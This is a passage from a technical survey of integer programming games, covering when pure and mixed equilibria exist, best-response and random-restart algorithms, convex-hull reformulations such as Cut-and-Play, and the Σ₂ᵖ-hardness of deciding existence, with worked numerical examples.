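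*Totally Unimodular Congestion Games* (Del Pia, Ferris and Michini, 2015) studies the case in which each player's strategies are the binary solutions of a system Ax ≥ b, where b is integer and A is totally unimodular. Total unimodularity means that every square submatrix of A has determinant 0, 1 or −1. Because b is integer, this ensures that all corners of the continuous relaxation are integer points. Route choice in a network has this form. In another of the paper's examples, taxi drivers choose shifts under rules such as one shift a day and at least five a week, and earn less in a shift when more drivers work it.

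The potential R alone guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and total unimodularity makes one easy to compute when all players have the same strategy set. The algorithm of Del Pia and colleagues first computes only how many players use each resource, which is all that R depends on. If zⱼ of the N players use resource j, adding up the players' constraints gives Az ≥ Nb. Because the costs never fall as use increases, the algorithm can minimize R subject to these constraints by solving a linear program. It then splits the totals into one feasible strategy per player, which total unimodularity makes possible.

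For example, suppose two drivers must each work two of three shifts. Shift 1 costs a driver 1 if they work it alone and 4 if both drivers work it. The corresponding costs are 2 and 3 for shift 2, and 2 and 5 for shift 3. The drivers fill four places in total, so R is smallest when its terms are 1, 2, 2 and 3, which means that one driver works shift 1, both work shift 2 and one works shift 3. So one driver works shifts 1 and 2, at a cost of 4, and the other works shifts 2 and 3, at a cost of 5. Neither can lower their cost by changing shifts.

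If the players have different strategy sets, a pure equilibrium still exists but can be much harder to find.

### Lot-sizing and kidney exchange

The lot-sizing game described earlier also has an exact potential. In the version that Carvalho and colleagues define, the price in period t is aₜ − bₜQₜ, where Qₜ is the total quantity sold by all firms. If firms p and k sell qᵖ and qᵏ, the revenue of each contains the same term, −bₜqᵖqᵏ. Apart from these shared terms, each firm's profit, including its setup, production and storage costs, depends only on its own decisions.

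Capacities limit production, and firms can sell or store only what they have produced or already hold, so the strategy sets are bounded. The potential is continuous and reaches its maximum, so the game has a pure equilibrium even though each firm makes yes-or-no setup decisions. This argument requires the price to fall linearly with total sales, but it allows any setup costs.

The earlier example with two firms, a price of 10 minus total output and a fixed cost of 5 is a one-period case. With outputs x and x′ and on/off variables y and y′, its potential is

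10(x + x′) − x² − x′² − xx′ − 5y − 5y′.

The potential reaches its maximum of 23⅓ when both firms are open and each produces 10/3. With only one firm open, it reaches at most 20. Both firms producing 10/3 is therefore a pure equilibrium, in which each earns about 6.1.

The kidney exchange game has a pure equilibrium for a simpler reason. Suppose each country chooses its best domestic plan and proposes no cross-border swaps. Neither country can improve its domestic plan, and neither can gain by proposing a cross-border swap alone, because a swap needs both countries' agreement. This equilibrium may be poor. Carvalho and colleagues note that when only cross-border swaps are possible, proposing nothing is still an equilibrium, although no patient receives a kidney.

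If every cross-border swap is worth the same to both countries, the game also has an exact potential: the sum of the domestic benefits and the common value of each agreed cross-border swap, counted once. Maximizing this potential does not always maximize the number of transplants. Suppose country A has two patient–donor pairs that can swap either with each other or each with a different pair in country B, and B has no domestic swaps. The domestic swap gives two transplants, and the two cross-border swaps give four. Both outcomes are equilibria with a potential of 2.

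### Best responses that rise with the rivals' choices

A pure equilibrium can exist without a potential function if players respond to higher choices by their rivals with higher choices of their own. Topkis developed this idea in the theory of supermodular games. For finite strategy sets, the theory makes three assumptions:

- Each strategy set is a lattice. If it contains x and y, it also contains x ∨ y, which takes the larger value in each coordinate, and x ∧ y, which takes the smaller value.
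- With the rivals' strategies fixed, a player's payoff f satisfies f(x ∨ y) + f(x ∧ y) ≥ f(x) + f(y). Roughly, raising one of the player's own variables never makes it less worthwhile to raise another.
- When rivals raise their variables, a player's gain from moving to a higher strategy never falls.

Players reach a pure equilibrium if they all start at their lowest strategies and take turns switching to best responses. As the others move up, a player never needs to move back down, so with finite strategy sets the players eventually stop. The same idea shows that an order-preserving function from a finite lattice to itself has a fixed point, which is the finite case of Tarski's fixed-point theorem.

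The lattice assumption is a serious restriction because budgets usually break it. Suppose A and B again choose between two items, each has room for one, and their payoffs are

A: x₁ + x₂ + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂

B: y₁ + y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₁y₂.

All the interactions are positive, so the two payoff assumptions hold. But each strategy set contains (1,0) and (0,1) but not (1,1), so it is not a lattice. A wants to hold the same item as B, and B wants to hold the other one, so there is no pure equilibrium. If each player had room for both items, the strategy sets would be lattices, and it would be an equilibrium for both players to take both items.

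### Two-group games

Sagratella proves that a pure equilibrium exists for a class of games in which some choices lead players to choose lower values for other variables. The players minimize costs, and every variable is an integer between a lower and an upper bound, with no other constraints. A player's cost may include any differentiable function of each of their own variables separately, a quadratic function of their own variables, and the product of each own variable with a function of the rivals' variables. Each function of the rivals' variables must be convex or concave.

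The main condition concerns marginal costs, meaning the rate at which a player's cost rises with one of their variables. It must be possible to divide all the variables into two groups so that raising one variable never increases the marginal cost of others in its group and never decreases the marginal cost of those in the other group. Raising a variable can therefore only strengthen players' incentive to raise others in its group and weaken their incentive to raise those in the other group.

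The proof gives an algorithm that starts one group of variables at their lower bounds and the other at their upper bounds, then lets the players switch to best responses. Each player can always choose a best response that only raises variables in the first group and only lowers those in the second. Since the bounds are finite, the process ends at a pure equilibrium.

The example with four equilibria is a two-group game, with x in one group and y in the other. If play starts at x = 0 and y = 9, player 1 moves to 1, player 2 to 7, player 1 to 3 and player 2 to 6. Player 1's best response to 6 is still 3, so they stop at (3,6). From the opposite corner they reach (6,3). Neither equilibrium maximizes the potential.

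If all players update at once, the number of rounds is at most the sum of the variables' ranges plus one. A two-group game with 200 players, five variables each and seven possible values per variable has 7¹⁰⁰⁰ profiles, but the process takes at most 6,001 rounds. The largest game in Sagratella's tests was this size.

The example with no pure equilibrium does not satisfy the grouping condition. Player 1's marginal cost is x + y − 9, which rises with y, so x and y would have to be in different groups. Player 2's marginal cost is y − x, which falls as x rises, so they would have to be in the same group.

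Sagratella applies the result to firms that set integer prices and face linear demand. Substitutes, such as two brands of coffee, go in the same group, and complements, such as printers and ink, go in different groups. A game between two firms therefore has a pure equilibrium whether their products are substitutes or complements. Earlier work by Yang covered only substitutes. Three products that are all complements do not fit into two groups, but the game still has an exact potential if, for each pair of products, the price of each has the same effect on demand for the other.

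A two-group game becomes supermodular if every variable in one group is replaced by its negative, because raising any variable then gives players more reason to raise the others. Sagratella presents two-group games as more general than supermodular games, which is true only if the variables are kept as they are. The two-group condition is best seen as a practical test for whether such a change of sign is possible.

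### Discrete fixed-point theorems

Other existence results replace the continuity in Kakutani's theorem with a condition on neighbouring integer points. In a theorem of Iimura, Murota and Tamura, a function f maps each integer point x of a box to a point f(x) of the box. Two integer points are neighbours if they differ by at most 1 in every coordinate. If no coordinate of f(x) − x is positive at one point and negative at a neighbour, f has a fixed point. The theorem also covers some sets other than boxes.

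To apply it to a game, let f keep a player's strategy unchanged if it is already a best response and otherwise move it to a best response. A fixed point is then a pure equilibrium. Suppose two firms choose whole-number outputs from 0 to 10, the price is 10 minus total output, and there are no costs. A firm's best response is 3 if its rival produces 4, either 2 or 3 if the rival produces 5, and 2 if the rival produces 6. Because of the tie at 5, a firm producing 2 or 3 stays where it is, so the direction of movement passes through zero instead of flipping. The same happens at every odd rival output, so the condition holds. One equilibrium is (3,3).

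The condition fails in Sagratella's example without an equilibrium, because player 1 wants to move up to 5 from (4,4) and down to 4 from the neighbouring point (5,5).

The condition is hard to satisfy. If a player has a single integer variable and always has a unique best response, a flip occurs whenever a rival's choice changes that response. Sagratella finds Yang's related results quite technical and hard to translate into general classes of games.

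### Best-response dynamics

In best-response dynamics, players take turns, and a player who can gain switches to a best response while the others keep their strategies fixed. The process stops when no player can gain by switching, so it can stop only at a pure equilibrium.

In a finite game with a potential function, best-response play always stops. Every switch raises the potential, so none of the finitely many profiles can occur twice. In the two-item example with equal interactions, players who start with different items need only one switch, but some other games take exponentially many.

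With continuous variables, the process may approach an equilibrium without reaching it. Suppose the two firms have a fixed cost of 5. If one firm starts by producing 5, its rival responds with 2.5, and the outputs that follow are 3.75, 3.125 and so on, approaching 10/3 but never equaling it.

In the original two-item example, the process never stops. Suppose both players hold item 1. B switches to item 2, A follows, B switches back to item 1, and A follows again, which returns them to the start. This cycle also proves that the game has no potential function, because a potential would have to rise at every switch yet return to its starting value.

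Best responses can cycle forever even when the game has a pure equilibrium. We can add a third item that also weighs 2, is worth nothing to a player who holds it alone, and is worth 3 to each player if both hold it. Both players holding item 3 is then an equilibrium. But if each starts with item 1 or item 2, neither ever wants to switch to item 3, and their best responses keep cycling between the first two items.

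The order of moves can also matter. Suppose the game with two items has a third player, C, who can end the cycle by switching strategy but wants to do so only when A and B both hold item 1. If the players always move in the order A, B, C, then B has just moved away from A's item whenever C's turn comes, so the cycle continues. If the order is random, C eventually gets a turn while A and B both hold item 1, and ends the cycle.

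### Random restarts

A random order cannot help players leave a cycle that has no exit, but starting again from another profile can. Lee, Hildebrand and colleagues (2026), in *Random-Restart Best-Response Dynamics for Large-Scale Integer Programming Games and Their Applications*, turn this idea into an algorithm for games with finitely many strategies:

1. Draw a random feasible profile.
2. Go through the players in random order, and let each one who can gain switch to a best response. This is one round.
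3. If nobody switched during the round, stop, because the profile is a pure equilibrium.
4. After R rounds without success, return to step 1.

The algorithm never needs a list of all the strategies. It finds each best response by solving that player's own integer program.

Let q be the probability that a single attempt reaches a pure equilibrium within R rounds. It is positive if the random draw can produce a profile from which best responses lead to an equilibrium within R rounds. Lee and colleagues prove that, if q is positive and restarts are unlimited, the algorithm finds a pure equilibrium with probability 1. With n players, the expected number of best-response problems it solves is at most nR/q. Because the attempts are independent, the probability that the first r all fail is (1 − q)ʳ, which tends to zero as r grows, and the expected number of attempts is 1/q.

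In the game with three items, suppose each player starts with a random item. One of the nine possible starts is the equilibrium and four are in the trap. In the other four, exactly one player holds item 3. If the other player moves first, that player also takes item 3 and they reach the equilibrium, but if the holder moves first, the holder drops it and they end up in the trap. The chance of success is therefore q = (1 + 4 × ½)/9 = ⅓. With R = 2, the bound is 12 best-response problems, and the chance that ten attempts all fail is under 2%.

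If every profile can be drawn as a starting point, q is positive whenever an equilibrium exists, because the algorithm might draw the equilibrium itself. The guarantee of eventual success is therefore no stronger than that of random guessing. The method's practical value depends on how large q is, and Lee and colleagues construct a knapsack-style game in which q is exponentially small. A failed search also does not prove that no equilibrium exists.

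Lee and colleagues estimated q for standard knapsack games that have a known equilibrium, using 100 random starts per game and R = 20. Every start succeeded in the 43 games with positive interactions. In the seven games with interactions between −100 and 100, the average success rate was 60%.

The main tests used 135 games with 2 to 30 players. In 81 knapsack games, each player chose from 100 items. In the other 54, each player was a county placing boat-inspection stations on its 50 lakes to keep out invasive species. With at most ten restarts of 20 rounds each, the algorithm found a pure equilibrium in 128 of the 135 games. When it started with nothing selected, it took an average of 2 to 3 seconds for each type of knapsack game, 7.5 seconds for county games with one invasive species, and 25.6 seconds for those with several.

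The success rate partly reflects the choice of games. In one of the three knapsack types, all interactions have the same value, so the game has an exact potential and an equilibrium must exist. For the type with negative interactions, Lee and colleagues narrowed the range of interaction values to between −20 and 0 because games with the original range often have no pure equilibrium. The seven failures were three games of this type and four county games with several species. The searches do not settle whether these games have an equilibrium.

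The largest test used data on boat trips among 9,182 lakes in Minnesota, with 84 counties as players and 436 inspection stations. A station at either end of a trip covered it, and each county counted only risky trips into its own lakes. No theorem guaranteed a pure equilibrium in this game, but the algorithm found one in 425 seconds when it started with no stations. The best equilibrium Lee and colleagues found covered 14% less risky traffic than their best statewide plan.

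They also studied a version in which counties count risky trips out of their lakes as well as trips into them. When a county moves its stations, it affects only trips that touch its lakes, and it now counts all of those. Its payoff therefore changes by the same amount as the statewide total. This makes the total an exact potential, so an optimal statewide plan is a pure equilibrium.

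## What is lost and kept when the integer requirement is relaxed

Solvers for integer programs depend on the continuous relaxation because it bounds the best integer value. Dropping the integer requirement only adds feasible points, so the best value over the relaxation is at least as good.

From two small examples, Carvalho and colleagues conclude that the relaxed game bounds neither the number of equilibria in the original game nor the payoffs in them. Relaxing a game gives every player new strategies. A player may prefer a new strategy to the one they used in an old equilibrium, new strategies may form equilibria of their own, and a rival's new strategy may lower a player's payoff.

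### Relaxed games can gain or lose equilibria

In the first example, player A chooses binary x₁ and x₂, player B chooses binary y₁ and y₂, and both maximize 5x₁y₁ + 23x₂y₂. A must satisfy 1 ≤ x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 2, and B must satisfy the same constraint on y₁ and y₂. Each player's only feasible strategy is (1,0), so the game has one equilibrium, in which each player's payoff is 5.

That equilibrium remains in the relaxed game, but the relaxed game also has others. If B chooses (0, ⅔), A's payoff is 46/3 times x₂, so A makes x₂ as large as possible by also choosing (0, ⅔). Both players choosing (0, ⅔) is therefore an equilibrium, with a payoff of about 10.2 for each. Both choosing (1, ⅓) is another, with a payoff of about 7.6.

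In the second example, relaxation destroys equilibria. The players again choose two binary variables each, with these problems:

A: maximize 12x₁y₁ + 5x₂y₂ subject to 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3

B: maximize 12x₁y₁ + 5x₂y₂ + 100y₁ subject to 2y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1

B cannot afford item 1, although it is worth at least 100. Both players taking nothing is an equilibrium, and so is both taking item 2, which gives each of them 5. In the relaxed game, B can buy half of item 1 and gain at least 50, while spending the whole budget on item 2 would bring at most 5. B therefore plays (½, 0) in every relaxed equilibrium, and neither of the original equilibria remains.

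In the relaxed game, A can play (1, t) in equilibrium for any t from 0 to ½, because B takes none of item 2, which makes A's share of it worthless. A earns 6 and B earns 56 in all of these equilibria. Carvalho and colleagues incorrectly state that the equilibrium with A playing (1, 0) is unique.

Relaxed equilibria do not always give an upper bound on the original equilibrium payoffs, although in both examples each player does at least as well after relaxation. In a smaller game, A chooses binary x with 2x ≤ 1 to maximize x − 4y, and B chooses binary y with 2y ≤ 1 to maximize y − 4x. Both must choose 0, so both payoffs are 0. In the relaxed game, each player raises their own variable to ½, and each gets a payoff of ½ − 2 = −1.5.

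A pure equilibrium of the relaxed game is also a pure equilibrium of the original game if every player's strategy satisfies the integer requirement, because a strategy that is best among a set of options is also best among any smaller set that contains it. However, a pure equilibrium of the original game may not be an equilibrium of the relaxed game, as the second example shows.

### The two-item example, relaxed

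In the two-item example, A's payoff is (1 + y₁)x₁ + (1 + y₂)x₂ and B's is (2 − x₁)y₁ + (2 − x₂)y₂. After relaxation, each player can take fractions of the items that add up to at most 1.5. Both items are always worth having, so each player uses the full 1.5.

If B held more of item 1 than of item 2, A would choose (1, ½). B would then choose (½, 1), which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out B holding more of item 2, so B must choose (¾, ¾). B will do so only if A also holds equal amounts, so A must choose (¾, ¾) too. This is the only pure equilibrium of the relaxed game, with payoffs of 2.625 for A and 1.875 for B.

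The original game has no pure equilibrium, and its mixed equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1.5. The relaxed solution also helps little in finding a mixed equilibrium, because no randomization over feasible strategies gives A each item with probability ¾. Every feasible strategy satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, so the two probabilities can sum to at most 1, and ¾ + ¾ = 1.5.

### Playing on the convex hulls

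The relaxed game fails here because its strategy sets contain points that no mixture of the original strategies can produce. The convexified game excludes these points by having each player choose from the convex hull of their original strategy set, while the payoff formulas stay the same. In *The Cut-and-Play Algorithm*, Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues (2026) prove that the pure equilibria of the convexified game correspond to the mixed equilibria of the original game when payoffs have a certain linear form.

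In this form, player p's payoff is

Πᵖ(x) = Σⱼ [cⱼ + gⱼ(x⁻ᵖ)] xⱼᵖ,

where the cⱼ are constants and each gⱼ is a product of factors, or a sum of such products. Each factor is a linear function of a single rival's variables, possibly plus a constant. Once the rivals' strategies are fixed, the payoff is therefore linear in player p's own variables. Knapsack games have this form.

Suppose that payoffs have this form and that every strategy set is nonempty and bounded. The theorem then has two parts:

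- If the players are in a mixed equilibrium, their average strategies form a pure equilibrium of the convexified game.
- Given a pure equilibrium of the convexified game, the players can each randomize independently over feasible strategies whose average is their point in the hull. Any such mixed strategies form a mixed equilibrium of the original game.

In both cases every player's expected payoff in the original game equals their payoff in the convexified one.

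The first step of the proof shows that expected payoffs depend only on averages. Let Xᵖ now stand for player p's random strategy and x̄ᵖ for its average. Then

E[Πᵖ(X)] = Σⱼ (cⱼ + E[gⱼ(X⁻ᵖ)]) x̄ⱼᵖ = Πᵖ(x̄).

The first equality uses independence, because the expectation of a product equals the product of the expectations only if the factors are uncorrelated. Independence also lets us split the expectation of each product inside gⱼ into a product of expectations, one per rival. Each of these is the expectation of a linear function of a rival's strategy, so it equals the function's value at that rival's average strategy.

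The second step is to compare deviations. With the rivals' averages fixed at x̄⁻ᵖ, player p maximizes the same linear function in both games, over the feasible strategies in the original game and over their hull in the convexified game. The two maxima are equal because the function is linear, as explained in the first section. In either game, player p cannot gain by deviating if and only if Πᵖ(x̄) equals this maximum. Since this holds for every player, an equilibrium of one game gives an equilibrium of the other.

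*When Nash Meets Stackelberg* (2019) contains an earlier version of the theorem, for games in which every player is the leader of a leader–follower game. The paper notes that the proof uses only the linearity of the payoffs, not the leader–follower structure.

The theorem also gives a second proof that mixed equilibria exist for this class of payoffs. The hulls are convex and compact, and a linear payoff is concave, so the theorem of Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan guarantees a pure equilibrium of the convexified game. This proof uses no infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem, even when some variables are continuous.

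In the two-item example, each hull is the triangle of nonnegative points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The argument for the relaxed game applies with 1 in place of 1.5, so the only equilibrium has both players at (½, ½). The table compares the three versions of the game.

| Game | Each player's options | Equilibrium | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing, item 1 or item 2 | Each item with probability ½ | 1.5 and 1.5 |
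| Relaxed | Up to 1 of each item, 1.5 in total | (¾, ¾) for both | 2.625 and 1.875 |
| Convexified | Up to 1 in total | (½, ½) for both | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Taking convex hulls also fixes the two examples from Carvalho and colleagues. In the first, each player's hull is the single point (1,0), so the extra equilibria disappear. In the second, B's hull is the segment from (0,0) to (0,1), so B can no longer take half of item 1, and both original equilibria return.

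### From a point in the hull to probabilities

To turn an equilibrium of the convexified game into mixed strategies, one writes each player's point as a weighted average of feasible strategies. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. In the two-item example,

(½, ½) = ½(1,0) + ½(0,1),

so each player takes each item with probability ½. No other weights work, because the three feasible strategies are the corners of a triangle and each point in a triangle is an average of its corners in only one way. That gives another proof that the mixed equilibrium is unique.

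In the small knapsack game from the tutorial by Carvalho and colleagues, player 1's probabilities of 2/9 and 7/9 are likewise the coordinates of a point in the convex hull of that player's feasible strategies.

If the bag has room for both items, one point can correspond to several mixed strategies. For example, (½, ½) is the average of (1,0) and (0,1), but also of (0,0) and (1,1). The player can take one item at random, or toss a coin to decide between taking both and taking neither. Both mixtures give every player the same expected payoffs, so an equilibrium remains an equilibrium if the player switches between them. Each equilibrium point in the hulls therefore corresponds to a family of mixed equilibria.

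Carathéodory's theorem again keeps the mixture short, but finding suitable strategies and weights can still be hard if the hull has very many corners.

### Nonlinear payoffs and correlated choices

The theorem fails if a player's payoff is nonlinear in their own variables. Suppose a player chooses x = 0 or x = 1 and maximizes 0.8x − x². The best choice is 0, which gives a payoff of 0, while 1 gives −0.2. On the hull, the interval from 0 to 1, the best choice is 0.4, which gives 0.16. Choosing 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise gives an expected payoff of −0.08 instead.

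Adding a variable s to stand for x² solves the problem. The feasible strategies (x, s) are then (0,0) and (1,1), and the payoff is 0.8x − s. The hull is the segment between these points, where s = x, so the payoff there is −0.2x and the best choice is again x = 0. *The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* uses this method to make any separable payoff linear, with one new variable for each nonlinear function of a player's strategy.

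The idea goes back to separable games, which Dresher, Karlin and Shapley introduced for two players with opposed interests. It also underlies the earlier limit on how many strategies a player needs to mix. Stein and colleagues give an example with cubic payoffs in which each player picks a number x from −1 to 1, represented by the point (x, x², x³). The pure strategies form a curve in space, and averaging the points on it according to each possible mixed strategy gives the curve's convex hull.

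Such a hull has curved sides, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it. The algorithm of Carvalho and colleagues requires hulls with flat sides, so the reformulation extends the theorem to games that their algorithm cannot handle. When all variables are bounded integers, the hull always has flat sides because each player has finitely many strategies.

The players must also randomize independently for their average strategies to determine expected payoffs. In the two-item example, suppose a third party tosses a coin to choose an item and sends both players to it. Each player's average strategy is (½, ½), and the payoff formula gives A 1.5 at these averages, but A earns 2 every time. Averages leave out how often the players' choices coincide, so a point in each player's hull is not enough to describe a correlated equilibrium.

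The published theorem also covers unbounded strategy sets, using the closure of each hull, which adds the hull's limit points. But a limit point need not be an average of feasible strategies. For example, player 1 can choose (0,0) or any point (x, 1) with x ≥ 0, and minimizes the second coordinate, while player 2 chooses any w ≥ 0 and maximizes (1 − x)w.

The closed convex hull of player 1's strategy set contains (1,0), where player 2 is indifferent between all values of w, so the convexified game has an equilibrium. In the original game, player 1 must choose (0,0). Player 2 can then always do better with a larger w, so there is no equilibrium. This counterexample is not an integer programming game. When the constraints are linear with rational coefficients, the convex hull is already closed.

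### What the hull reveals about pure equilibria

An equilibrium of the convexified game may also be a pure equilibrium of the original. Harks and Schwarz (2021), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Mixed-Integer Variables*, give an exact test for games in which players minimize costs. They replace each player's cost with its convex envelope, the largest convex function on the hull that does not exceed the cost at any feasible strategy. A profile of feasible strategies is a pure equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium of the resulting game and every player's envelope equals their original cost at that profile. The result extends to games with shared constraints.

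A linear cost is its own envelope, so the second condition holds automatically. The pure equilibria of a knapsack game are therefore those equilibria of its convexified version where every player's point is a feasible integer strategy. The two-item example has no pure equilibrium because the only candidate, (½, ½), is not a feasible strategy.

For some games, the continuous relaxation equals the hull. Harks and Schwarz call these games hole-free when their costs are also linear in each player's own variables. In one of their examples, players send whole units of flow through a network with whole-number capacities. The relaxation also equals the hull under the totally unimodular constraints of the previous section.

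Relaxing such a game loses no information about mixed equilibria if the payoffs have the linear form, but it still doesn't guarantee a pure equilibrium. If the players in the two-item example must take exactly one item, the constraint x₁ + x₂ = 1 describes the convex hull exactly, and the relaxed equilibrium is still the fractional point (½, ½).

### Approximating the hull

Most formulations are looser than this, and their hulls are hard to compute. Duguet, Harks and colleagues (2025), in *Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems*, observe that the theorem replaces the difficulty of the integer requirement with that of constructing the convexified game. Sets somewhat larger than the hulls are a natural compromise, but they can change the equilibria just as the continuous relaxation does.

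Enlarging even one player's set can eliminate every equilibrium, as an example from *The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* shows. Player 1 chooses a real number x ≥ 1, player 2 chooses y between 1 and 2, and both minimize xy. The equilibrium is (1,1). If player 2 can instead choose any y from −1 to 2, player 2 always picks −1. Player 1's cost is then −x, which has no minimum, so the enlarged game has no equilibrium. This failure depends on x being unbounded. If the enlarged sets are convex and compact and the payoffs have the linear form, the enlarged game always has a pure equilibrium, though it may lie outside the hulls.

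Removing strategies can also create an equilibrium that the full game does not have, as Carvalho and colleagues note in their tutorial. If player 1 in the original version of this game must choose x ≥ 2, the equilibrium becomes (2,1). Both strategies are feasible in the full game, but player 1 would deviate to x = 1.

Enlarging the players' sets removes no profitable deviation, so any equilibrium of the enlarged game that lies inside the hulls is also an equilibrium of the convexified game, and its points can be turned into a mixed equilibrium of the original. If a player's point lies outside the hull, some linear inequality holds throughout the hull but fails at that point. In the two-item example, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 is such an inequality for (¾, ¾). Adding it to both players' constraints reduces the relaxed regions to the hulls, and the next equilibrium is (½, ½). The Cut-and-Play algorithm searches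 for mixed equilibria by adding inequalities in this way, without first describing the hulls in full.

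## How hard it is to decide existence and to find an equilibrium

Deciding whether an integer programming game has an equilibrium is in general harder than solving an integer program, assuming some widely believed conjectures are true. Part of the difficulty is that checking whether a single profile is an equilibrium requires solving an integer program for each player.

### Checking a proposed equilibrium

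To check whether a profile is an equilibrium, one computes each player's best response and sees whether it gives the player a higher payoff than the current strategy. A mixed profile requires solving the same number of optimization problems, because only pure deviations need checking.

If the game is given as a payoff table, each of these problems can be solved by reading one row or column. In the 30-item knapsack game, each requires solving a knapsack problem with up to a billion feasible selections. Integer programs are NP-hard, as *Locally Optimal Solutions for Integer Programming Games* (2025) notes. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

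It can be easy to prove that a profile is not an equilibrium, because one better strategy for one player is enough, but proving that it is an equilibrium requires ruling out every deviation. Suppose a player has a budget of T and can choose among items with weights q₁, …, qₖ, each worth its weight, and one extra item that weighs T and is worth T − 1. Taking only the extra item is a best response exactly when no subset of the other items weighs exactly T. With weights 2 and 3, it is a best response for T = 4, where the other items are worth at most 3 within the budget, but not for T = 5, where they are worth 5.

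Deciding whether some subset has a given sum is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard. Checking an equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as confirming that the answer to an NP-complete question is "no". The class coNP consists of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs.

### Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists

A game has a pure equilibrium if this statement is true:

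there is a profile x such that, for every player p and every strategy x̂ᵖ, Πᵖ(x) ≥ Πᵖ(x̂ᵖ, x⁻ᵖ).

The statement has two quantifiers, "there is" followed by "for every". Checking the inequality for a given profile and deviation takes polynomial time. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of yes-or-no questions of this form. NP is the class of those that need only "there is", and coNP is the class of those that need only "for every". A correct guess for a question in NP can be checked quickly, but checking a correctly guessed profile for a question in Σ₂ᵖ may still require solving a hard problem for each player.

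More alternating quantifiers give higher classes, and together these classes form the polynomial hierarchy. Nobody has proved that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP. If the two were equal, every higher class would equal them too. Complexity theorists consider such a collapse unlikely (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024, *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*).

In 2017, Carvalho and colleagues proved that deciding whether an integer programming game has a pure equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is in Σ₂ᵖ and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. This holds even when there are only two players, all variables are binary, and each player's payoff is linear in that player's own variables.

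The proof starts from a blocking problem known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A blocker removes some items, subject to a budget, and a packer tries to fill a bag of capacity B exactly with the rest. The question is whether the blocker can prevent this. In the game, the packer also has a safe option, which fills the bag and gives a payoff of B − 1. The blocker can match the packer's items instead of blocking them. Matching rewards the blocker and makes the matched items worthless to the packer, but when the packer takes the safe option, the blocker gets a higher payoff by not matching.

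If blocking some set of items keeps the packer from earning more than the safe option is worth, then the blocker blocks those items, the packer takes the safe option, and neither can gain by deviating. Otherwise no profile is stable. Suppose the items weigh 2 and 3, the capacity is 5, and the blocker's budget is too small to block either item. The packer prefers both items, worth 5, to the safe option, worth 4. The blocker then matches both items, the packer switches to the safe option, the blocker stops matching, and the packer returns to the items. If the budget allowed the blocker to block one item, the packer would earn at most 3 from the other, and the safe option would be part of an equilibrium.

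Membership in Σ₂ᵖ also requires the profile to have a short description. Bounded integer variables ensure this, but continuous ones may not. Duguet and colleagues construct a three-player game with quadratic costs and rational data whose only pure equilibrium contains the irrational number 2 − 2√2, so a list of fractions cannot describe it exactly. For such games, proving membership requires a further argument, but the hardness result still applies.

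Unbounded integers raise a similar problem, because a solution might need numbers with exponentially many digits. In *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) ruled this out for leader–follower problems with linear objectives and constraints. This let them prove that these problems are Σ₂ᵖ-complete for general integer variables, settling a question open for more than 40 years.

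### Deciding whether a mixed equilibrium exists

Deciding whether an integer programming game has an equilibrium remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete when mixed strategies are allowed, even with two players, as Carvalho and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper. They translate the Subset-Sum-Interval problem into a game. Given positive integers q₁, …, qₖ, R and r, with r ≤ k, the problem is to decide whether some integer S from R to R + 2ʳ − 1 is not the sum of any subset of the qᵢ. The condition r ≤ k excludes only trivial cases because, as Bolte and colleagues explain, k numbers have at most 2ᵏ subset sums, which cannot cover a range of more than 2ᵏ integers.

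The hardness of Subset-Sum-Interval goes back to a puzzle by Lewis Carroll about a captive queen who escapes from a tower with a pulley and two baskets. Eggermont and Woeginger (2012), in *Motion planning with pulley, rope, and baskets*, encoded logical formulas in the weights of the items in the baskets. Each integer in a certain range stands for one way of setting half of a formula's variables to true or false. Some set of items has exactly that weight if and only if the remaining variables can be set to make the formula true. Asking whether some integer in the range is not the weight of any set of items therefore means asking whether there is a setting of the first half of the variables such that, for every setting of the rest, the formula is false. Bolte and colleagues had to spell out this link because the 2012 paper proves its theorem for the puzzle and not for Subset-Sum-Interval.

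In the game, player Z chooses a whole number z from R to R + 2ʳ − 1, which acts as the capacity of a bag. Binary variables z₁, …, zₖ indicate which items of sizes q₁, …, qₖ go into the bag, and a binary variable z₀ indicates whether Z adds a filler of size ½. With Q = q₁ + … + qₖ, player Z solves

maximize ½z₀ + Σᵢ qᵢzᵢ + Qz(2w − z) subject to ½z₀ + Σᵢ qᵢzᵢ ≤ z.

Player W chooses a number w from R to R + 2ʳ − 1 and a real number w₀ with no bounds, and maximizes

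(1 − z₀)w₀.

W's payoff does not depend on w, so W is willing to choose any value. As in the earlier example with an unbounded variable, an equilibrium exists only if Z is willing to pack the filler with certainty, because otherwise W has no best response.

Suppose that some S in the range is not a subset sum. Let W choose w = S and w₀ = 0. The last term of Z's payoff is then

Qz(2S − z) = QS² − Q(z − S)²,

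so Z loses at least Q by choosing any capacity other than S. Better packing cannot make up for more than this loss, because the contents of the bag are worth at most Q + ½, and with z = S the filler alone is worth ½. Choosing z = S is therefore optimal. No set of items fills this bag exactly, and all item sizes are whole numbers, so at least one unit stays free and Z adds the filler. W then earns 0 whatever W does, so neither player can gain by deviating.

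Now suppose that every integer in the range is a subset sum. For any capacity z that Z chooses, some set of items fills the bag exactly and is worth z. If Z packs the filler, the items can take up at most z − 1, so the contents are worth at most z − ½. Z therefore never packs the filler, even if W randomizes, and the game has no pure or mixed equilibrium.

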